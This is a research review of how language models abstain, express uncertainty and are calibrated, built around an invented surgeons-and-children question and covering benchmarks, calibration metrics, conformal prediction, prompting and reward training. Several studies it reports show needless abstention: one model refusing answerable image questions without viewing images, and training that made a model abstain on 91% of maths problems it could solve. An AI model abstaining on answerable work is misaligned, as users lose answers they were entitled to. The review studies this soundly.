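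Results from recent models show why both rates are necessary. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that study land changes in satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-6 Astra gave that answer in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, so the two models look about equal if only missed abstentions are counted. But on answerable questions that involved recognising something in the images, Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs and Opus in 4.2%. Astra usually did so after only two or three steps and without viewing an image.

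It is fairer to compare the rates on matched questions, since the clear questions in a test may simply be easier or worded differently. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. They then made a twin of each question by replacing the right answer with another wrong one. Eight models answered every version three times, including these four:

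| Model | Abstained with the right answer offered | Abstained with it removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |

The difference averaged only 5.05 points across the eight models and was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable. Most of the variation in how often models abstained therefore had little to do with whether a right answer was available. However, no expert reviewed the questions, so some supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

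Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is among the options, but the questions come from specialised papers, and a model that doesn't know the finding may be right to abstain. The reported rates imply that, out of 100 such questions, Astra got about 34 right and 3 wrong and abstained on 63, while Terra got about 52 right and 48 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, Terra scores higher. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.4 points per wrong answer, and at a penalty of 1 point Astra leads by 31 points to 4. The hypothetical models A and B followed the same pattern but tied at a much higher penalty.

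For surgeons, the twins should differ by as little as possible. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds ambiguous questions from clear ones in this way. Its instructions identify the phrase that ties a question to one answer, such as a year or a place, and require the ambiguous version to change as little else as possible. A set of surgeon questions could look like this:

| Question | Gold answer | Shortcut it exposes |
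|---|---|---|
| Do surgeons work with children? | sometimes | always committing |
| Do paediatric surgeons work with children? | yes | "sometimes" whenever surgeons and children appear together |
| Do surgeons have medical training? | yes | "sometimes" for every question without "all" or "some" |
| Does a surgeon always work with children? | no | "sometimes" whenever exceptions exist |
| Dr Lee is a surgeon. Does Dr Lee work with children? | unknown | guessing from what most surgeons do |
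| Dr Lee is a surgeon who treats only children. Does Dr Lee work with children? | yes | "unknown" for every question about a named person |

The test can then score questions in pairs, such as the two about Dr Lee, and give a point only when a model answers both correctly. A model that always says "maybe" gets the clear question in every pair wrong, and one that never says it gets the mixed question wrong, so both score zero. Model B got 70% of mixed questions and 85% of clear ones right, so it would get about 60% of pairs right if its successes on the two kinds were independent.

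## When is a "maybe" calibrated?

A model can say "maybe" on the right questions and still be more or less sure than it should be. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its claims turn out to be true. To test this for yes/no forecasts, suppose we ask a model about 100 named surgeons and it gives each a 70% chance of working with children. The model is calibrated at that level if about 70 of them do, and overconfident if only 40 do.

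Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The overconfident model has a gap of 0.30.

Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a forecaster who always states the overall rate is calibrated. If 30% of surgeons work with children (the invented figure again), a model that answers "30%" for every named surgeon has an ECE of zero, but it can't tell a parent which surgeon to ask for. Its forecasts are also miscalibrated within groups such as paediatric surgeons, nearly all of whom work with children. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group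 on a list chosen in advance.

A single outcome also can't show whether a forecast was calibrated. Dr Lee either works with children or doesn't, and neither result shows whether 30% was the right probability. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by writing case descriptions from simulated worlds whose rules they set, so they know each true probability. One imaginary company, for example, has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in cases about peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in cases about credit risk and covert data transfer. A simulated hospital would allow the same test for questions about surgeons.

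### Three things that "maybe" could match

A "maybe" with a number attached could be describing any of three things:

- the chance that the statement is true
- the share of cases in which it holds
- the share of people who would answer "maybe"

Suppose a model has read a complete survey and is sure that 30% of surgeons work with children. Its confidence should then vary with the statement:

| Statement | Confidence |
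|---|---|
| Some surgeons work with children. | about 100% |
| Between 29% and 31% of surgeons work with children. | about 100% |
| All surgeons work with children. | about 0% |
| Dr Lee, a surgeon picked at random, works with children. | 30% |

The share and the confidence are equal only in the last row, where the model has no information about Dr Lee except the job. If the model is told that Dr Lee works at a children's hospital, its confidence that Dr Lee works with children should rise to nearly 100%, while the share of surgeons who do so stays at 30%. So "maybe, 30%" is a poor answer to "Do surgeons work with children?", because it makes a precisely known figure sound uncertain. The share of people who would say "maybe" is a third quantity, which could be 5% or 50% depending on how people use the word.

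The same probability can also reflect different amounts of information. Suppose one model has information that exactly half of surgeons work with children, while another has none and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Both give a 50% chance that Dr Lee works with children. But if someone asks whether two randomly chosen surgeons both do, the first model's answer should be 25% and the second's 33%. The second answer is higher because if one surgeon works with children, the unknown share is more likely to be high, which makes the other surgeon more likely to work with children too. Dai and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues (2024) that uses predictions about pairs of answers for a similar purpose.

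Researchers often treat the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words as a measure of its certainty. *Certain but not Probable?*, by Toney and Wails, raises a related concern about this measure. A model asked for the result of a fair coin toss should give "heads" and "tails" 50% each, and that even split would reflect the coin's odds rather than a lack of information.

### Not knowing the answer and not knowing the question

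Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when it would remain even with full knowledge. Many also count uncertainty caused by unclear questions as aleatoric. In an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), "Who won the championship in 2024?" is uncertain because it doesn't identify the championship, whereas a precise question about an obscure fact is uncertain only for those who don't know the fact. The question about Dr Lee and the one about an unidentified "this surgeon" differ in the same way.

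*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses "aleatoric" more narrowly, for questions that have several right answers even when their meaning is clear. For example, the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, but the question of which medicine treats type 2 has several plausible answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates three sources of uncertainty because they call for different responses. A model should look the answer up or abstain when it lacks knowledge, can give any right answer when there are several, and should ask what the question means when it is unclear.

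Tomov and colleagues prove that the spread of a model's answers can't by itself measure the model's knowledge. A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time may be guessing, or its answers may accurately reflect a question with two acceptable answers.

Tomov and colleagues also tested this on six versions of three open models. One common method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. On trivia questions with one right answer, the method correctly identified which of two questions the model knew less about in 73–91% of pairs. On questions with several right answers, this fell to 52–67%, where guessing gives 50%. However, they estimated the "true" distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each one. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna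 33%. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its answers still count as far from the "true" distribution.

*Why Don't You Know?* tested sixteen methods of measuring uncertainty on 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with essential context missing. The methods all did worse on average when the questions included the second or third version, but for opposite reasons. When there were several right answers, the models spread their probability over them, so correct answers looked uncertain. When context was missing, the models kept answering according to one reading of the question, so they looked confident.

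One method was to ask the model how confident it was. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61 at separating good answers from bad ones when each question had a single right answer, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.26 when questions had several right answers, and 0.42 when half the questions were missing context. The 0.42 depends on a strict rule that counted any direct answer to a question with missing context as wrong.

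*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question was ambiguous made it easier to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty. This held for every model and uncertainty measure tested.

### Scoring a forecast over three answers

A model can give probabilities to "yes", "no" and "maybe" instead of picking one answer, and the three-class Brier score can measure how accurate those probabilities are. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other two. It runs from 0, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, to 2, when it gives a wrong answer a probability of 1.

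Suppose 30% of judges answer "yes" to "Do surgeons work with children?", 20% answer "no" and 50% answer "maybe". If one randomly chosen judge supplies the right answer, the expected score is

(1 − Σp²) + Σ(q − p)²

where p is the share of judges who give each answer, q is the model's probability for it, and Σ means adding up over the three answers. The first part is 1 − (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25) = 0.62, which no forecast can avoid because the judges disagree. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the judges' split.

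| Forecast (yes / no / maybe) | Unavoidable part | Distance from the judges | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its lowest expected score by reporting the split it believes in. Putting all the probability on "maybe", the most popular answer, scores no better than dividing it evenly between "yes" and "no". Giving all three answers equal probability requires no knowledge of the question, yet it comes within 0.05 of the best possible score. On questions this divisive, a good forecaster can therefore score only slightly better than an ignorant one.

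Tomov and colleagues divide uncertainty in the same way, though with a different formula. One part comes from variation in the true answers, and the other from how far the model is from those answers.

### When the judges disagree

Many tests discard the judges' split and keep only the majority answer as the gold label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows that this makes a perfect model of human judgement look badly calibrated.

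Imagine 100 questions on which judges always split 30/20/50. The perfect model gives "maybe" a 50% probability each time. Because "maybe" is the most common answer to every question, the model's accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 50%, and its ECE is 0.50. Raising the probability of "maybe" to 100% would reduce the ECE to zero but increase the expected Brier score from 0.62 to 1.00.

The same thing happens with real data. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 pairs of short texts, each with 100 human votes. For most pairs, judges decide whether the first text makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. By design, the collection favours pairs on which earlier judges had disagreed. On whether an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom was sewing, the votes split 35, 31 and 34.

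On about 1,500 of these items, a forecaster that reproduced the human votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than the forecaster.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the judges' votes on each item instead. Their main measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the judges' vote shares. For the 30/20/50 split, a model that gives "maybe" a probability of 1 has a DistCE of 0.5. They use two other measures to check whether the model is as undecided as the judges and whether it ranks the answers in the same order.

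These measures also show that a lower ECE can be misleading. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number to make its probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very poor forecasts after the correction, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

DistCE needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but with one vote per item it rewards overconfidence. For the 30/20/50 split, a forecast of 100% "maybe" would get an average DistCE of 0.50, while a forecast that matches the split would get 0.62 (lower is better). The Brier score doesn't have this problem. More votes also make the share of judges giving each answer less noisy. With 100 judges, a share near one half is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

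*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses human disagreement to decide when a model should abstain. Khurana and colleagues note that most language datasets have only three to five judgements per item, too few to learn how opinion is distributed, so they trained a second model on ChaosNLI to predict the votes. The main model answers only if its probabilities are close to that prediction. This worked better than existing methods on comparing texts, and about as well on detecting hate speech. But a model that correctly predicts an even split also meets this condition, so they tried adding a penalty for indecision. For the surgeon question, that penalty could suppress a "maybe" that accurately reports what people would say.

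Even a perfect match with the judges shows only what those judges would say. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of votes may combine groups with different views. Hospital staff and parents, for instance, might know different surgeons and so disagree about whether surgeons work with children.

### Answering only when confident

Once a model has a confidence score, it can answer the questions on which it is most confident and abstain on the rest. Early work on this approach mostly used clear questions. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to questions with several readings, using Google's PaLM model. PaLM first stated how it read the question, then answered that reading.

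They compared several ways of measuring PaLM's confidence. One used the probability that PaLM gave to its answer. Another had PaLM answer the question ten times with some randomness, and measured confidence as the share of those answers that matched its preferred one. For each method, they measured how many questions PaLM could answer while staying at least 80% accurate.

| Questions | Confidence measure | ECE | Share answered at 80% accuracy |
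|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | answer probability | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| Clear | repetition | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| Including ambiguous ones (AmbigQA) | answer probability | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| Including ambiguous ones (AmbigQA) | repetition | 0.120 | 26.2% |

Repetition helped a little on clear questions and a lot on AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous ones. It raised the share of AmbigQA questions answered by Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, from 27.3% to 52.9%. But PaLM's best accuracy at identifying ambiguous questions was only 58%, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

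These results look more encouraging than those in *Why Don't You Know?*, partly because the two studies define a right answer differently. Cole and colleagues accepted an answer that was right on any reading of the question, while *Why Don't You Know?* required the model to ask for clarification when context was missing. A model that consistently answered about the wrong surgeon could therefore be marked right by Cole and colleagues but would be marked wrong in *Why Don't You Know?*. *Position*, whose subtitle calls uncertainty measurement in language models "just unsupervised clustering", objects more broadly that most methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, so they miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Ten identical answers to "Do surgeons work with children?" would likewise show that the model answers consistently, not that the question has one right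 answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, try to detect unclear medical questions before a model answers them. A user might ask "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without giving details about their health. To build a test, they had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets by removing details, using vaguer words or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a simple classifier to tell clear questions from unclear ones using a model's hidden state.

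The classifier worked on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When it flagged a question as vague, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy was on average 9.5 percentage points higher than when the models never asked for clarification. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one dataset, it rose from 48.6% to 59.4%.

That is probably close to a best case, because real users may not know the missing details or provide them. The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so it didn't penalise needless requests for clarification. A system that always asked for clarification could have done at least as well on average. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites, since the same procedure produced the vague questions in all three datasets.

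The study's calibration figures apply to the classifier, not to the medical answers. On one dataset, the classifier for Qwen ranked a vague question above a clear one 99.9% of the time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, so its scores were poor estimates of the probability that a question was vague.

### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction lets a model give a set of answers, such as {yes, no}, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The method works with any model that gives each answer a probability:

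1. Collect questions with known labels that the model hasn't trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct label of each question.
3. For 90% coverage, find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 0.25.
4. For a new question, include every answer with a probability of at least 0.25.

If the model gives "yes" 45%, "no" 40% and "maybe" 15% for "Do surgeons work with children?", the set is {yes, no}. If it gives "no" 97% for "Does a surgeon always work with children?", the set is {no}. The first set leaves both answers open, as a "maybe" would, but it doesn't show whether some surgeons work with children and others don't, or whether the model lacks information. A set with every possible answer always contains the right one, so a useful method also has to keep its sets small.

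The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A threshold set on questions about pilots might not give 90% coverage on questions about surgeons. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across all questions. With 80 clear questions and 20 mixed ones, a method could cover all the clear answers and only half of the mixed ones, and still reach 90% overall.

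If disputed labels are settled by majority vote, the guarantee covers only the majority answer, a problem that Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) address in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. When judges split 30/20/50, with half choosing "maybe", the set {maybe} always contains the majority answer but contains a randomly chosen judge's answer only half the time. Stutz and colleagues found the same problem in a study of skin conditions, where doctors often disagreed about the diagnosis. Sets that should have covered 72% of the experts' labels fell short by about 10 percentage points on average.

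Their solution is to draw labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. A question with the 30/20/50 split would be labelled "yes" 30% of the time, "no" 20% and "maybe" 50%. With one draw per question, the usual guarantee holds. Several draws make the results more stable but weaken the proven guarantee. Someone who aims for 90% coverage can then be sure of only 80%, though coverage in the experiments stayed close to the target. Setting aside some of the labelled questions for an extra correction nearly restores the full guarantee.

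The repaired guarantee still concerns what experts would say. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that matching expert judgement is the best possible result when the true probabilities are unknown. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) shows that a guarantee about the true probabilities requires an added assumption, such as a limit on how far the judges' shares can be from those probabilities. For surgeons, staff records could supply the true share directly, but they couldn't show whether "maybe" is the right word for it.

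### What number does "sometimes" stand for?

When a model answers in words, calibration also depends on what listeners take the words to mean. "Always", "often" and "sometimes" mainly describe the share of cases in which something holds, while "maybe" mainly describes how likely something is. In surveys, people typically place "always" close to 100%, "often" at roughly 70–80%, "maybe" near the middle of the scale and "sometimes" at roughly 20–30%, though individual answers vary a good deal.

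If 30% of surgeons work with children, then by these typical values "Surgeons sometimes work with children" fits, while "Surgeons often work with children" suggests far too many. "Maybe" could also mislead if a listener took it to mean that about half of surgeons do, or that the speaker was only 50% sure.

The percentage a word conveys also depends on the subject. If 5% of surgeons operated on the wrong patient each year, people might well say it happened often, because they expect it to happen almost never. A fixed table that translates words into percentages would not account for this.

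Researchers need two tests to check whether a model uses words like "sometimes" as people do. In the first, they ask people and the model what percentage "sometimes" suggests in the same sentence. In the second, they tell both that 30% of surgeons work with children and ask which word fits. A model might pass the first test and fail the second, for example by saying that "sometimes" means about 25% but using it for shares of 70%. It would then mislead people even though it could define the word correctly.

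Asking for numbers avoids the translation but doesn't ensure good calibration. In *Why Don't You Know?*, models varied greatly in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, even on clear questions with one right answer. On the same scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43. These scores don't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

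### A test that needs no gold labels

Some errors are detectable even if nobody knows how many surgeons work with children. Suppose the question is about surgeons in general, "usually" means more than half of them, and "sometimes" means at least one. If surgeons always work with children, then they usually do, and if they usually do, then they sometimes do. A model's confidence should therefore satisfy

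P(always) ≤ P(usually) ≤ P(sometimes)

| Model | "Always" | "Usually" | "Sometimes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 99% | passes |
| B | 30% | 20% | 90% | fails by 10 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | passes |

(These figures are invented.) Model B's estimates can't be right, whatever the facts, because it gives a stronger claim a higher probability than a weaker one. Model C passes although its answers are useless, so the test can reveal bad confidence estimates, but passing it doesn't show that a model's estimates are good. Adding "never" makes the test harder to pass, because P(never) and P(sometimes) should add up to 100%.

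The test has to define its terms. In conversation, "sometimes" often suggests "not always", so a person who believes that all surgeons work with children may reasonably reject "sometimes" as too weak without being incoherent. The three questions also have to be read the same way, since "always" could refer to every surgeon while "sometimes" refers to one surgeon's working days.

The generic "Surgeons work with children" has no fixed place in this order, because whether people accept a generic doesn't depend only on prevalence. A model could therefore be coherent whether it was more or less confident in the generic than in the "usually" version.

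### What a calibration test requires

A test of whether a model's "maybe" is calibrated should have the following:

1. **A fixed reading.** The researchers should decide whether a question is about every surgeon, surgeons in general or one surgeon's working days before they collect any answers. Otherwise, the model may appear miscalibrated simply because the judges understood the question differently.
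2. **A named target.** "What share of surgeons work with children?", "How sure are you of that figure?" and "What share of people would answer 'maybe'?" are separate questions, and a model should answer them separately.
3. **Enough judges per item.** If the target is what people would say, about 100 judges per item give a reasonably precise figure. If the target is the share of surgeons, the test needs staff records instead, and more judges won't help.
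4. **Checks by type of question.** Suppose a model is always 60% confident and gets 90% of clear questions and 30% of mixed ones right. With equal numbers of each, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it is underconfident on one type and overconfident on the other. Each type also needs plenty of questions, because Dai and colleagues found that a standard estimate of error within groups can be above zero even for the true probabilities.

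## Can models be taught or told to say "maybe" at the right times?

Prompts and training can both make a model hold back much more often, but getting it to hold back on the right questions is harder. The main studies used factual questions, maths problems and medical cases, and none reports results for generalisations with exceptions. Applying their findings to a question like "Do surgeons work with children?" is therefore partly guesswork.

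### Do models represent the reasons separately?

If a model's hidden states looked the same whether it lacked a fact or faced an unclear question, it would be hard to teach the model to respond differently to the two. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* looked for differences in the hidden states of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers matched clear questions with ambiguous ones, questions about a real novel with the same questions about an invented one, and harmless requests with harmful ones. For each type of pair, they averaged the hidden states over 64 questions that call for abstention and 64 that don't, and called the difference between the two averages an abstention direction.

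Shifting Qwen's hidden states along these directions changed its behaviour. Qwen first gave a confident answer, 1940, to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. After a shift towards the ambiguity direction, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant. But such shifts also made it abstain on more of the clear questions.

The three directions overlap slightly. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Even a small overlap can matter. When the researchers shifted the model away from the harm direction, it stopped saying that it didn't recognise a film character and invented an actress for the part. A developer who tries to reduce needless safety refusals could therefore get more invented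 facts.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for a signal that a statement is neither true nor false. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, on 16 open models using statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

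Older probes, which have only two classes, true and false, often put these statements in one of them with high confidence. The new probe separated "true", "false" and "neither", and it also performed better on a subject it hadn't been trained on. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so "neither" doesn't have to be a midpoint between them.

The "neither" signal could still reflect unfamiliar words, because all three subjects used invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether their directions influence what a model writes, but only for "true", so it is unknown whether the "neither" signal affects a model's answers.

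Together, the two studies cover about half of the five reasons why a yes or no may be unavailable:

| Reason | *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |
|---|---|---|
| The kind has exceptions | no | no |
| The question has several readings | yes, through names that several things share | no |
| The context is missing | yes, through a missing detail such as a year | no |
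| The case is borderline | no | no |
| The answerer doesn't know | roughly, through invented things | roughly, through invented things |

Asking about invented things is only a rough way to study ignorance, because an invented novel has no author to know. The gap in the first row matters most here. A model that knows that 30% of surgeons work with children (the invented figure again) doesn't lack knowledge, so it might show no "neither" signal for "Surgeons work with children", even if many people would call the sentence neither true nor false. An easy first test would be to run the existing probe on that sentence and on the same sentence with "all" and "some".

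### Telling a model to ask

A plain instruction to ask when a question is unclear did little for early models. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, tested a version of GPT-3 on 200 pairs of trivia questions. One question in each pair was clear, and the other lacked a detail, as in "Where in England was she born?" They compared the plain instruction with a procedure in four steps:

1. Show the model a few questions marked as ambiguous or not, and have it mark the new one.
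2. If the new question is clear, answer it.
3. If it is ambiguous, have the model write a clarifying question.
4. Give the model the user's reply, and have it answer the original question.

A second model, which could see the clear version of the question, played the user. The first model earned one point for a right answer, or 0.8 if it had asked for clarification it didn't need.

| Method | Score out of 100 |
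|---|---|
| No instruction to ask | 34.3 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 48.3 |
| Detect ambiguity, then ask | 54.4 |

Always asking did well partly because half of the questions were ambiguous. The reported scores imply that a model that always asked got about 55% of the ambiguous questions right, compared with roughly 16% for a model with no instruction. On the clear questions, asking barely helped and lost the model a fifth of each point. With the same penalty, always asking would do worse than never asking if fewer than about one in five questions were ambiguous. The right penalty is debatable, since Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.8 arbitrarily and didn't measure how much a needless question annoys people.

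The procedure would probably suit "Does this surgeon work with children?", which closely resembles "Where in England was she born?" It suits "Do surgeons work with children?" less well, because that question doesn't need clarification.

Worked examples in the prompt can do more than a plain instruction. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5 five examples each, one of them unanswerable. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) then abstained on 59% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and the largest (32 billion) on 66%, up from 57%. The middle one didn't abstain any more often, but it correctly explained what was missing for 37% of the unanswerable questions, up from 2%.

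### From 8% to 97%

The largest reported change comes from medicine. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that a framework called BODHI raised one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions from less than 8% to 97%. The exact figures are in the journal paper, *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026).

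BODHI first has the model break down its uncertainty about a case, then applies rules that depend on how confident the model is and how complex the case is. In a routine case with high confidence, the model proceeds. If it is uncertain, it asks for more information, and if the stakes are also high, it refers the case to a human expert. Arslan and colleagues tested this on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical test questions, with five runs per model:

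| Model | Responses with an appropriate clarifying question, before | After | Change in overall response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.8% | 97.3% | +16.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 73.5% | +2.2 points |

A prompt can turn a model that almost never asks into one that nearly always does. This doesn't necessarily make the answers much better. GPT-4o mini asked in almost three quarters of cases, but its overall quality barely improved.

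These rates are also weak evidence of whether the model asks at the right times. The project's page, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, says that models should ask "nearly always" in these cases. If so, 97% is about right, but a model that asked every time would do at least as well. Testing whether BODHI is selective would require adding cases in which nothing is missing. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that they had tested the framework only on written cases, not with clinicians at work.

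### Questioning itself before answering

A model can also check whether it has what it needs before it commits. In Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, the main version of this method works as follows:

1. The model lists the pieces of information that the question requires.
2. It rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1.
3. If the average is at least 0.9, it answers, using only the pieces that passed. Otherwise it abstains.

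Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models chose a wrong answer 13.1% of the time. Self-questioning reduced this to 8.9%, and every model improved. But about 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model had answered correctly without self-questioning.

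Right answers fell from 86.9% to about 78.6% of all questions, so the models gave up roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. Abstaining at random would have been worse, because about 87% of the answers withheld would have been correct. Under the scoring rule that penalises errors, the method improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about twice the credit for a right one.

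The trade-off was much better on harder questions. On 300 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, five models cut their wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to about 55.6%. Caution is worthwhile there if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. A model that rarely errs has less to gain from caution, so a threshold that suits obscure questions can be too cautious for easy ones.

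The models' confidence ratings were also bunched together, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed almost nothing.

Self-questioning could even give false reassurance on the generic surgeon question, because it checks whether the model has enough information, not whether that information supports a one-word answer. A model with good figures about surgeons would rate every piece of information highly, pass the threshold and then choose "yes" or "no".

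### Training with a reward for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a different grading scheme. The model attempts each question several times, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1.

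The training compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same question. Suppose a model makes two attempts, and one is wrong while the other is "I don't know". If both lose a point, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it is above the average and becomes more likely. But if the other attempt is right, "I don't know" is below the average and becomes less likely.

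Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with search results supplied:

| Points for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

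The order matches the formula for when committing gives a higher expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for errors, a model should commit above 0% confidence if abstaining loses a point, and above 25%, 50% and 75% for the next three rewards. The reward clearly controls how cautious the model becomes, though the results don't show whether it learned those exact thresholds.

Part of the improvement came from more right answers, but only when the model had search results. Without them, Llama mostly learned to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Across four test sets, its share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its share of right answers slipped from 32.1% to 31.0%.

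Training a model to copy "I don't know" can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. For comparison, Wei and colleagues took questions that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts, relabelled them "I don't know" and trained the model on those labels. On school maths problems, which weren't part of the training, it then abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. Before this training, the model had got 83.0% right. The version trained with three rewards got 84.6% right and rarely abstained.

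However, the three rewards wouldn't teach a model to say "some do" if the grader treats that answer as abstaining. As in a test, the grader has to count "some do" as a right answer, separate from "I don't know".

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a model more reward for abstaining on questions it is less likely to get right. It estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on one minus that chance. Abstaining earns about 0.9 on a question the model gets right one time in ten, and about 0.1 on one it gets right nine times in ten. If the model starts to abstain too often overall, the reward shrinks and can become a penalty. This helps to separate hard questions from easy ones, but it doesn't separate questions where the model lacks knowledge from questions where the facts are mixed. If the surgeon question has an arbitrary yes/no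 label and the model matches it half the time, abstaining would earn the same reward as it would on a fact the model half knows.

### Training a model to say what is missing

Liang and colleagues also trained their smallest model to explain why it abstains. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. On an answerable question, it lost a point for abstaining.

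| Version of the model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained, with the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
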